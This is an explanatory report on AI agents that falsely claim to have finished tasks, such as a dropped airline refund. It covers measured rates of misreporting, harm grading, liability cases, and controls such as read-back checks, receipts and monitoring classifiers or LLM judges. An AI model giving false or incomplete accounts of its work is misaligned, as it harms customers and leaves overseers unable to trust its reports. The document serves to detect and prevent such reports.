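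Ordinary chat users object far less often. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with AI systems and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. When they replaced the original 2024-era responses with ones from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Some users may have noticed the problem and simply left, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how many were fooled.

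### When users doubt true reports

Putting a warning on every message doesn't help users pick out the false ones, and it causes warning fatigue, in which people start to ignore a warning because it is usually needless. If the airline adds "please verify this refund" to all 10,000 of its monthly messages, 9,800 of them will carry the warning needlessly. If half of the customers then phone to check, the airline takes 5,000 calls to find about 100 failures, and the callers learn that the warning is nearly always wrong. The next time, they may ignore it even when the refund is missing.

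Other users may keep checking everything, or redo the work themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with conversational agents, notes that relying too little on AI has been studied less than relying too much but can be as harmful. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that checking everything also removes the reason for delegating.

He et al. measured some of the drawbacks of involving users. In an alarm-setting task, the agent's initial plan was perfect. With automatic execution, 95% of runs ended correctly when participants could not edit the plan, but only 75% did when they could. Being involved also made the work more demanding for participants.

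Warnings about uncertainty are more useful when they vary with the actual risk. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with low-confidence answers. In those cases, people judged better whether the model was right, but their own final answers were no more accurate. For a refund, the equivalent is a warning that appears only when something about that payment is unconfirmed. The assessor should estimate how often users rely on true reports as well as false ones, because a change that halves belief in both may do more harm than good.

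### Measuring reliance in a live product

The most direct method is to check what each user did after a false report that an audit has already found. If the airline finds 18 customers with missing refunds and 3 of them had complained before the dispute deadline, it can estimate that the other 15, or 83%, relied on the report. The 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 61% to 94%. The airline should pay customers as soon as it discovers the error, but paying them ends the observation, so the most informative cases are those whose deadline has already passed.

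Such cases take time to collect, and a company will want signals that it can read every week.

The checking rate is the share of users who open a booking page, payment status or file after receiving a report. It can overstate oversight, because some users open a booking page just to find their seat number, and the page may only repeat what the agent wrote. It can also understate oversight, because an airline can't see a customer check the payment in her banking app. It helps to compare the rate after true reports with the rate after false ones, because equal rates mean that nothing in the false reports is prompting users to look.

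Repeat contacts, in which a customer comes back about the same refund, show that the customer has doubts. Many of these customers are merely impatient, and their refunds arrive the next day. Customers who believe the report don't call, and neither do those who have given up or gone straight to their bank. If repeat contacts rise after a redesign, the agent may be making more false reports or customers may be catching more of them, and only the audited rate of false reports can show which. Disputed card charges reveal some of the customers who went to their bank, but the disputes arrive late.

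*Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a record of accept-or-reject decisions can't distinguish review from rubber-stamping. In a workplace, a 98% approval rate could mean that reviewers carefully checked a good agent's work or that they approved nearly everything without checking. A company can test its reviewers by placing known errors among the files in a training exercise and counting how many they catch, although people who suspect an exercise may read more carefully than usual.

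Surveys are cheap, and they can reach people who noticed a problem but didn't complain. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* asks users how easy a failure was to notice and how likely they would be to delegate similar work again. Users can answer the first question only about failures they know of. Asking how confident they are that they would notice a false report doesn't solve this, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident even when they had missed defects.

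## Grading the harm

When an agent tells a customer that her refund failed, she or the airline will usually try again. After a false report of success, neither has a reason to retry, so the failure goes uncorrected and the damage can grow until somebody discovers it. The harm of a false report is therefore the damage the failure does beyond what it would have done if the agent had reported it honestly.

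### One refund, reported honestly and falsely

The timeline below follows the $686 refund that a payment queue confirms and then drops. All the dates are invented, and so is the bank's 30-day limit for disputing the charge.

| Day | The agent reports the failure | The agent reports success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I couldn't confirm your refund, so a colleague will look into it" | "Your $686 is on its way" |
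| 1 | A clerk finds no payment in the ledger and sends the refund again | The agent closes the case |
| 5 | The money arrives | The customer sees no refund and assumes that her bank is slow |
| 30 | | The deadline for disputing the charge passes |
| 34 | | Her card statement arrives without the refund, and she calls the airline |
| 35 | | A clerk finds "refund issued" in the case record and sends her back to her bank |
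| 60 | | The airline checks the ledger after a written complaint and pays, or she gives up |

If the agent reports the failure honestly, the customer waits five days and an airline clerk spends a few minutes on her case. If it falsely reports success, she loses two months, the chance to dispute the charge and perhaps the whole $686. The airline still owes her the money, but the agent's entry in the case record is evidence against her claim.

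Let $L(t)$ be the loss if somebody discovers the failure $t$ days after it happens. Discovery comes at $t_H$ after an honest report and at $t_F$ after a false one. If $A$ is the cost of anything the user does in the meantime because she believes the report, the false report adds

$$L(t_F)-L(t_H)+A$$

If $L$ stays the same over time, as with PocketOS's deleted database, the delay adds nothing. A running cost, such as the bill for the oversized cloud database, makes $L$ rise steadily, and a missed deadline makes it jump. $L$ can also accelerate when other people build on the result. An analyst can correct an invented revenue figure in her own notes in a minute, but a few weeks later the figure may be in a valuation, a board paper and an offer letter. The last term, $A$, covers actions such as wiping a backup, which can destroy more than the original failure did.

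### A four-step scale

Tang and colleagues graded damage in real coding sessions by how easily somebody could reverse it. Reversibility is a sensible basis, but it changes with time. The dropped refund, for example, is easy to fix on day 1 but hard to fix on day 34. An assessor using the scale below therefore takes the day of discovery from the scenario, then judges each column as of that day. The grade is the highest of the three results.

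| Grade | Can anyone undo it? | Who has acted on the report? | Has a deadline or safety margin passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nuisance | Yes, by doing the task again | Only the user, who has lost some time | No |
| 2, repairable | Yes, with ordinary repair work or expense | One other person or system, which can reverse its action | A margin has shrunk, but nothing has expired |
| 3, serious | Only in part, or only through a dispute | Several people or systems, each needing a separate correction | Yes, but another remedy remains |
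| 4, lasting | No | More people or systems than anyone can trace | Yes, and no remedy remains |

The delay before discovery has no column of its own because it matters only through the deadlines that pass in the meantime, and a separate column would count it twice. The passenger whose wheelchair nobody requested may discover the error within hours of booking and still miss her flight. If the scenario has no discovery date, not even the date of an audit, the assessor can use the last date on which anyone could have fixed the problem.

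The second column counts only the people who relied on the same report. If 18 customers each receive a false report about their own refund, that makes 18 separate cases with the same grade, which the frequency estimate already includes. The scale also doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a $5 refund that nobody can recover gets the same grade as a lost archive. The risk register should list the size of the loss next to the grade.

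Applied to the six scenarios, the scale gives these grades.

| Scenario | Honest report | False report | What decides the grade for the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped refund | 1 | 3 | The bank's deadline has passed, but the customer can still claim from the airline |
| Untested bug fix | 1 | 2 | The developer has to end an outage and release a new fix |
| Unread contracts | 1 | 3 | The company can now only negotiate over the penalty |
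| Invented revenue figure | 1 | 4 | The deal has closed, and the seller's file was correct all along |
| Photo archive | 2 | 4 | The user has wiped the backup |
| Refund agent and complaints agent | 1 | 3 | The complaint period is over, and the second agent has cancelled the reminder |

The photo archive starts at 2 because the user may have to restore files from the backup even after an honest report. The invented revenue figure drops from 4 to 2 if a colleague opens the file before the deal closes. If the airline compared the queue's confirmations with its payment ledger every week and resent whatever was missing, earlier discovery would also lower the refund customer's case from 3 to 1, without any change to the agent.

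### Damage in real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues' data suggest that such severe outcomes are rare, at least in programming. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 90.50% led only to lost effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, an agent's changes to a login service destroyed user data, and a later change would have deleted the replacement too.

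These figures cover every kind of episode, including ignored instructions and faulty code. Fewer than a quarter of the episodes involved misreporting. Most of the 11 severe cases came from agents acting without permission, for example by finalising a release, and an accurate report afterwards would not have prevented that damage.

The definitions also make it hard for a false report to count as damage. An episode belongs in the "effort/trust cost only" category if a misleading claim took up the developer's attention but never changed the project. In the paper's example of misreporting, an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. That episode has the effort-only label, presumably because he found the fault immediately. If he had released the software first, the same false report could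 have led to an outage.

Severity was one of the two least reliable labels. Two experts gave the same severity in 71% of 100 test episodes, and GPT-5.4, which labelled the full set, matched their agreed answer in 64%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of episodes with hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. Because 2% is almost thirty times 0.07%, the finding that severe damage was rare is more reliable than the exact figure. An assessor should expect similar disagreement over the four-step scale and have two people grade each scenario separately.

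### Nuisance, or harm that somebody stopped

Tang and colleagues think the damage stays small because developers are watching and step in before it spreads, though these numbers could also mean that misbehaving agents are mostly a nuisance. They point out that 91.49% of the visible fixes followed a developer's objection, while agents corrected themselves in 2.99% and the developer took over in the rest.

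The 91.49% is weaker support for this than it looks, because it is a share of only the 1,504 episodes with a visible fix. The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown. The method also favours fixes that follow an objection, because the study counts only episodes that drew one. It would miss an agent that withdrew its own false claim before anyone complained.

Comparing types of tool also gives mixed results. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks to command-line agents and to work more closely with agents in code editors. If close supervision limits harm, command-line sessions should show more of it. When damage occurred, it reached outside systems, such as live deployments, more often in command-line sessions (7.82% against 1.60%). But a slightly smaller share of command-line episodes caused any damage (7.7% against 9.0%). The tasks and the agents also differed, so supervision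 may explain neither result.

The nuisance reading has a larger gap, because the data leave out any harm from false reports that developers believed. The logs show that the harm was usually small when a developer caught the problem during the session. That would be expected under either reading, so the figures aren't evidence for one over the other.

Researchers could check in the same logs whether damage is greater when more messages pass between a false claim and the objection. If it is, early discovery probably limits the damage. The comparison would have to match tasks of similar size, since large tasks allow both longer delays and more damage. A cleaner test would audit a random sample of unsupervised tasks and grade the harm found there. Until somebody does this, 90.50% is a reasonable guide for a coding tool whose users run the result within minutes, but a poor one for a refund agent,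 whose customers have little to object to until the money fails to arrive.

### Who bears the loss

The person who believes a false report usually bears the loss first. In the refund example, the airline is better off while the customer waits, because it still has her $686. A company that graded harm by its own costs would rate this failure as harmless. The grade should reflect the loss to whoever suffers it, and a separate entry can record what the company might have to pay later.

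A small-claims ruling against another airline, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), gives some idea of that liability. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's actual policy excluded claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

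Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, about 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the refund.

The chatbot had given wrong advice about a policy but had not claimed to have done anything. A customer who receives a false report of a refund could try the same argument, but the airline already owes her the fare. To win more, she would probably have to show that believing the report caused her a further loss, such as overdraft charges.

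The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since addressed agents directly. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. The guidance warns against misleading customers by omission as well as by false statements, so failing to mention a seat fee could matter. However, its example of a refund agent covers whether the agent correctly decides who is entitled to a refund, and does not advise businesses to confirm that the money was sent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, although the consumer law behind it is.

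In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published its view of how existing English law treats harm from AI that no contract covers. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a company's website as the company's own, and should judge negligence by the company's choices in design, testing and deployment. On that approach, an airline that had never tested what its agent reports when a payment fails would have a weak defence. If no one is at fault and no contract applies, the person who suffered the loss generally bears it.

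The taskforce also expects companies to be held responsible for harm from an AI system acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. Published measurements of false reports make it harder to call such reports unforeseeable. A court may reduce the damages if the user was careless too, and is more likely to do so if the user is a business than a private customer. The manager who signed off 200 contracts without reading any would therefore be more likely to have damages reduced than the refund customer.

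Courts elsewhere have reached different results on different facts. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the linked sources. In January, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the developer of a chatbot that invented a university campus and promised compensation if it was wrong. The court found that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make commitments on its behalf, according to Sixth Tone. That user was asking for general information, whereas an airline uses its agent to handle customers' refunds. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a wrong answer can mislead a customer or interfere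 with her legal rights even when the agent's promise is not binding.

None of these cases was decided on an agent's claim to have completed a task, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) described liability for agents as a wide-open question. Legal remedies also depend on the customer discovering the error and deciding that the sum is worth claiming, and few people would pursue $686 for 15 months. Unless the company itself looks for the customers it misled and pays them, the assessor should assume that those customers will bear the loss.

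## Making the agent check before it claims

A company can prevent these losses to customers by stopping a false report before anyone reads it. The controls that do this differ in how much evidence they provide that the agent took the action it reports. They range from an instruction to be honest, which provides no evidence, to a message from the customer's bank, which provides a great deal but takes days to arrive.

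### Telling the agent to report problems

The easiest control to add is a few extra lines in the agent's instructions. Guo and colleagues tested this on three models that had often left failures unreported, adding instructions not to guess or simulate results and to report anything abnormal promptly. On tasks with an attached file, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5.

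That is a large effect for so little work, but Kimi K2 still hid half of its failures even when plainly told not to. Newer models may follow such instructions better. The experiment also can't show whether the instruction makes agents report problems that don't exist, because no agent could complete any of the tasks as asked. To test for this, an airline should give its agent the same instruction on refunds that succeed and count how many the agent calls doubtful.

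Instructing the agent to report anomalies helps only if the agent can see them. When the payment queue confirms a refund and then drops it, the agent sees nothing abnormal, so the instruction would probably prevent none of the 18 false reports a month in that scenario.

Rewriting the tool's message can help there. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its searches matched 4,772 documents but fetched only 20, and the output began "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave three models the same search results with this incomplete wording and with a clearer wording that stated the limits and sometimes told the model how to handle them. With the clearer wording, unsupported claims about how much text the tool had searched fell from 100% of answers to 8%, those about totals fell from 62% to 0%, and those about estimated page numbers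 fell from 100% to 20%.

The clearer wording barely helped when users asked for a scan number that the output did not contain. Agents still made unsupported claims in 94% of answers, mostly by presenting a number as the scan number when the output labelled it a document number. The equivalent repair for the airline would be to change the queue's message from "Refund confirmed" to "Request received, no payment made yet". The agent would then have the right information but could still ignore it.

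### Rewarding the model for admitting failure

Training is a control available mainly to the model's developer. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", such as modifying code that didn't exist. OpenAI responded that year by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Every claim of success on such tasks is false, so the grader can safely score the admission higher.

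Results since then are mixed. GPT-5 was honest about documents that did not exist but often hid failures caused by broken or missing tools. OpenAI recorded fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the flags cover more than false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, the three GPT-5.6 models, all released after OpenAI introduced the training, gave a misleading report in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. In 48.4% of those reviews, they explicitly claimed a complete review.

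Newer models still make false claims on other kinds of work. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks that involved controlling simulated robot arms, such as building a house of blocks from a picture. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 70.9% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.1%.

The training may still have helped, because Smyth and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Their tasks also differed from those in the training. OpenAI rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible, whereas every file review was possible and the agents stopped early. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it didn't finish one.

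The training may also have changed how the reports mislead. About half of the misleading reports from the GPT-5.6 models make an explicit false claim, and the rest leave the gap unmentioned. For the three Claude models in the same tests, about nine in ten make an explicit false claim. A penalty for false statements could teach a model to leave a gap unmentioned, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways that could also explain the different proportions.

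Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because they think the pressure to appear finished runs through all of a model's later training. They cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests with agents. A developer could measure the effect of training on impossible tasks by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one copy trains on such tasks. The developer would then give both copies impossible, tedious and easy tasks, and count false reports of failure as well as false claims of success.

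Even with excellent results, the airline would know only how often the model misreports on average, not whether a particular customer has her $686.

### A read-back check on a refund

A read-back check is a fresh query of the system state between the action and the report. For the refund it has four steps.

1. Write. The agent's software gives the refund a unique reference and sends the request with the booking, amount and card.
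2. Query afresh. The software asks the payment ledger for the entry with that reference, whatever message the queue returned.
3. Compare the fields. The amount, currency, card and booking in the ledger must match the request, and the status must be "paid".
4. Report. If everything matches, the refund is done. If the ledger shows a rejection, it has failed. If there is no entry yet, or the entry is still in progress, it is pending, and the software sets a time for the next check.

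Besides confirming that an entry exists, the agent has to check that it is complete and is the right one. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a system can create an invoice record but leave required fields empty. A query can also return the wrong record. In Jeffries's archive, almost every document number was also a valid number for an unrelated page scan, so a request with the wrong kind of number returned that scan with the success code "200 OK".

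Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let their check return "unknown" as well as true or false, which the refund check needs too. But an airline would need to change the rest of their design, because they built it to stop agents from repeating an action after a timeout. It runs the check only when the tool's response is ambiguous and accepts a plain success message as it stands, so it would miss the dropped refund. If its checks stay inconclusive, it eventually returns "failure", and a customer might hear that nothing had happened while her refund was on its way. The airline's check has to run after success messages too, and "pending" has to remain a possible result.

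*Callability Is Not Operability*, by the independent researcher Wang (2026), is the best test of whether checking improves the final report. The tools sometimes reported success when the change had not happened, or failure when it had. The same models did the same tasks with and without a way to check the outcome. Access to the check reduced wrong final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. They fell by 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but did not fall for GPT-5.6 Sol.

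Sol gained nothing from the check because it already worded its reports cautiously. But it gave misleading reports of nearly all its incomplete file reviews, so a model's caution in one kind of work does not justify skipping the check in another. Because Wang triggered the faults deliberately in artificial systems, the figures estimate the effect of a check when a tool's response is wrong, not how often tools give wrong responses.

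Each check adds a query and a short wait. Most of the work is in deciding which fields prove that an action happened, and somebody has to do this separately for every action the agent can report.

### Where the check goes wrong

A refund can take hours or days to appear in the ledger. If the check runs after one second and treats a missing entry as a failure, the agent may send a second refund. The unique reference, which engineers call an idempotency key, guards against this if the payment system uses it to recognise a repeated request and pay only once. Wang found that interfaces with such protections reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points when the action had succeeded but the response was lost.

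Checking before retrying also helps. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues simulated an agent that had to register a customer and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried blindly repeated an action in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked first. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did about as well as one that did both. The simulations were small and used only one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, but they suggest that the airline gains more from the check than from the retry.

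The query may also read a copy of the database, as often happens in large systems. The copy can lag behind the original, which makes a completed refund look missing. A copy can also make an unfinished refund look complete. If the booking page changes to "refunded" as soon as the agent submits the request, an agent that checks the page is only reading back its own input. The check should read the record that changes only when money moves.

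A tool may return a success code when it has only received a request. Wang's test system logs when it accepts a request, starts the work, commits the change and generates a response. A payment tool could send its success message at the first stage, before any money has moved. The agent can truthfully say "I refunded your fare" only after the change is committed, so the airline has to find out which stage its tool's message refers to.

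Some actions leave no record of their outcome for the agent to check. Suppose the agent phones a hotel to ask for a late check-in. The phone system can show that a call took place and how long it lasted, but not that the hotel will keep the room. The agent can truthfully report "I called at 14:10, and the person who answered agreed to hold the room". To claim more, it needs a written confirmation from the hotel that it can check.

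An agent can check every action and still leave the task unfinished. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and ran each version 60 times. Telling the agent about failed actions lowered the share of failed attempts that it claimed to have completed from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% (15 of 20). The version with retries had the lowest share but the most false claims, because it failed more often. A refund agent could make the same kind of error by confirming that the $686 fare refund went through and closing the case without refunding the $40 seat fee. The list of things to check has to come from the customer's request, because a list of the agent's actions would leave out whatever the agent forgot.

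An agent may claim success without checking the result. In a subset of the robot tasks, Claude made 69.7% of its false claims without observing again after acting, and Astra made 92.1% of its false claims that way. If the check matters, ordinary software should run it so that the agent can't skip it.

### Reports that software fills in

Software can also write the part of the report that claims completion. The agent would still greet the customer and answer her questions, but the sentence about the refund would come from a template, such as "We refunded $686 to your card on 3 March, reference R-20931." The program fills in the amount, date and reference from the payment ledger. If the ledger has no matching entry, the customer sees that the refund is pending or has failed.

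This works only if the model can't make the claim elsewhere in the message, for example by adding "you're all set" below the template. The airline can restrict the model to a few approved sentences at this point, which makes the conversation stiffer, or scan the rest of the message for claims of completion, which will miss some.

The same approach works for claims about reading. For the 200 contracts, a program can compare the folder with the files in the run log and print "Opened 120 of 200 contracts", followed by the names of the other 80. That count can still overstate what the agent has read, since it may have opened a contract without reading the penalty clause.

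Companies can build the recording on hooks that the major agent frameworks already provide, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). Hooks are points at which ordinary software can observe each tool call and its result. The system the paper proposes also sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log after every entry, which would expose later changes. But the log contains the result that the tool reported, so if a faulty payment queue reported a refund that never happened, the log would preserve the false report.

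It also matters who writes the record. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's own log lists three emails, while the gateway that all outgoing email must pass through shows four. The gateway's record is the better source because the agent can't add, change or omit entries. Similarly, the receipt number a customer sees should come from the payment system and link to that system's page, because the agent could invent a number that it types itself.

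A genuine receipt can support less than the report claims. Yang and colleagues describe a developer whose application failed because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. It could have provided a genuine link to the new code, but that code discarded every database command it was supposed to run, and the developer got the same errors after a restart. The changed code shows only that the agent made a change, so a report that the error is fixed needs a successful run of the program as its receipt.

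That run also has to use the final version. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build and improve other agents. Its reviewers found nine final reports that contradicted the records. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. A receipt should therefore identify the version it applies to. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also links the exact wording of a claim to the passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the steps the agent had taken by then. That much detail may be worthwhile for a contract audit, but the receipt for a refund needs only the ledger entry.

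In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports of completion and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they support focusing on reports of completion first.

### Done, not done and not checked

Most final reports are written in paragraphs, where a missing item is easy to overlook. A list built from the customer's request makes the omission visible.

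| Request | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the $686 fare | Done | Payment ledger, 14:32, reference R-20931 |
| Refund the $40 seat fee | Not done | No refund request in the log |
| Arrange a wheelchair | Not checked | Request sent at 14:35; no reply from the airport |

Every item on the list starts as "not done". It moves to "not checked" when the log shows that the agent acted, and to "done" only when a read-back or an outside confirmation succeeds. A pending refund stays at "not checked", with the date of the next check. If the agent forgets the seat fee, that item stays at "not done", whether or not the agent reports the omission.

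The basis needs its own column because a green tick can stand for very different amounts of evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the word "verified" should never appear alone. The label should name who or what did the checking, the source of the evidence, how independent the checker was of the agent, and when the checking stopped. A customer doesn't need all of that on her phone, but the app can show her "paid, according to the payment ledger", which is only a few words longer than "verified".

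The list has to stay current, since a customer may reopen it a week later. If most items read "not checked", customers would learn to ignore the label. The remedy then is to add read-back checks, because removing the label would only hide that they are missing.

### Confirmation from a second party

The strongest evidence that a task succeeded comes from a person or system that can see the result and did not do the work. A bank can notify the customer when the money arrives, and a hotel can email a confirmation from its own booking system. For software, a separate test server can run the tests and block the release if they fail. Such a check may explain why false reports were rare in the telecom runs Advani analysed, where the simulated customer could check the repair.

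Confirmation that a task succeeded must come from a source other than the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights in a browser. It clicked, then announced "Perfect!" without taking the page snapshot it needed to see the result. It then created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". A traveller who checked her calendar would have found what looked like independent confirmation, although the agent had written it.

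A second language model is cheaper than a human checker and can catch many false claims if it sees the right evidence. Bai and colleagues gave a judge model only the final camera images that the robot agents had already received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of Astra's. Astra's judge was the same model without the task history, so the agent had received enough evidence to recognise those failures but had not used it. Before relying on such a judge, an airline would also need to know how often it rejects successful work.

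A judge that reads the same faulty tool message as the agent catches almost none of the agent's false answers. Jeffries showed three models false answers about search coverage, totals and page estimates, together with the incomplete tool output. The models accepted the answers in all 90 judgments, but rejected them in all 90 when given clearer output. In another test, on 46 false answers that agents had written, judges accepted 96% when asked whether the tool output supported the answer. They accepted 98% when asked instead whether the answer was correct, and 61% when given the missing facts with the original question. They rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness. A model that reviews refund reports should therefore see the payment ledger and be asked whether the customer has been paid.

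Confirmation from outside is often slow. The bank's notice may arrive days after the conversation ends, and until then the agent can accurately say only that the refund is pending. Someone at the airline, or a scheduled program, has to check the case on the promised date, because a customer whose money never arrives will get no notice.

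## Finding false reports in live traffic

Some false reports will get past every check, so a company also has to search its finished tasks for them. The completion rate won't reveal them if it is calculated from the agent's own reports. Suppose the airline's agent completes 9,000 of 10,000 requests, reports failure on 800 and falsely claims success on 200. The reported completion rate is 92%. If a new version also completes 9,000 but reports only 500 failures, the rate rises to 95%, although the only change is 300 more false reports.

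Advani excluded two AppWorld agent designs because they always wrote "success" on finishing. A completion rate based on that status would be 100% for both. Standard technical monitoring may miss the problem too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that an agent can stop early without raising an error or causing an unusual delay.

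### Comparing reports with the system state

For refunds, the most reliable monitor is a scheduled program that compares every reported refund with the payment ledger. It resembles a read-back check but runs later and on all finished tasks, so it also catches refunds that were pending when the agent reported them but later failed. The program should also look for payments missing from the reports.

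*OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compares programs of this kind with an LLM judge, a language model that decides from the run log whether the agent succeeded. On 120 runs, the programs matched the human verdict 113 times and the judge matched it 95 times. The programs read the exact state of the application, while the judge often saw only part of a terminal's output and had to infer the rest.

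The program also has to extract the agent's claim, which is easy with a template sentence but harder with free text. If the agent claims to have read or checked something, the program has to compare that claim with the run log.

The stored records must also be detailed enough. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a scheme for verifying claims about agent tests, makes the general point that no later analysis can recover a distinction that the records dropped. If the airline's log records both a queued refund and a paid one as "success", nobody can tell them apart from that log.

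### Classifiers trained on past runs

When a company has no record to check an agent's report against, it can look for runs that resemble earlier false successes. Advani trained small classifiers to do this on the tau2-bench customer-service runs. The classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learn which ones distinguish false successes from successful runs. They then give each run a suspicion score.

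Advani measured the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s_F$ is the score of a randomly chosen false success and $s_S$ that of a randomly chosen successful run,

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_F>s_S)+\tfrac12\,P(s_F=s_S)$$

A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing, and 1 means every false success scores higher than every successful run.

On tasks that were not in the training data, a classifier built from decision trees scored 0.83 and a simpler linear classifier scored 0.85. DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, did no better than either. The linear classifier's score depended heavily on how much the test runs differed from the training runs.

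| Test runs | AUROC, linear classifier |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the same runs | 0.91 |
| An agent model absent from the training data | 0.90 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.85 |
| Airline runs after training on the other domains, or retail runs likewise | 0.70 |
| The other of airline and retail, with 50 labelled examples of each class added | 0.79 |
| The same with 100 labelled examples of each class | 0.83 |

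An airline that installed a classifier trained on a shop's conversations would therefore need labelled examples of its own. If 2% of its tasks end in a false success, it would have to audit about 5,000 tasks to find 100 examples. Testers could produce examples faster by breaking tools on purpose, though those examples might not resemble the live cases. The classifier also needs retraining as models change, because one trained on runs from 2024 scored only 0.73 on newer runs.

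The AppWorld result doesn't show whether the classifier can tell a false claim of success from a true one, which is what a monitor has to do. The classifier read the sequence of requests to the apps and reached 0.95 on unseen tasks, but all 1,879 runs in that test had failed. It was therefore separating false claims of success from failures that the agent had admitted, and the agent's own status field already does that perfectly.

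The tau2-bench test may have a milder version of this problem. Advani selected the false successes by their claims of completion, while successful runs can end in any way, including a correct refusal. A classifier could therefore score better just by recognising such claims. The classifier did almost as well without the closing message (0.92 against 0.93 on the random split), so the earlier parts of the run also contain useful information. A fairer test would compare false successes only with successful runs that end in a claim of completion.

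### LLM judges

Most companies that automatically monitor agents use a language model to judge whether each run succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge assessed runs under five conditions: the full run, the run without its closing message, the run without any of the agent's own words, the run with a checklist of completion criteria, and the full run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Three judges also received the full run with the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

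| Judge | Full run | No closing message | Checklist | No agent text | Turn by turn | Task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested |

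No combination had an AUROC above 0.65 for separating false successes from successful runs. On AppWorld's request sequences, the best judge scored 0.54, and Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 as Advani gave it more information.

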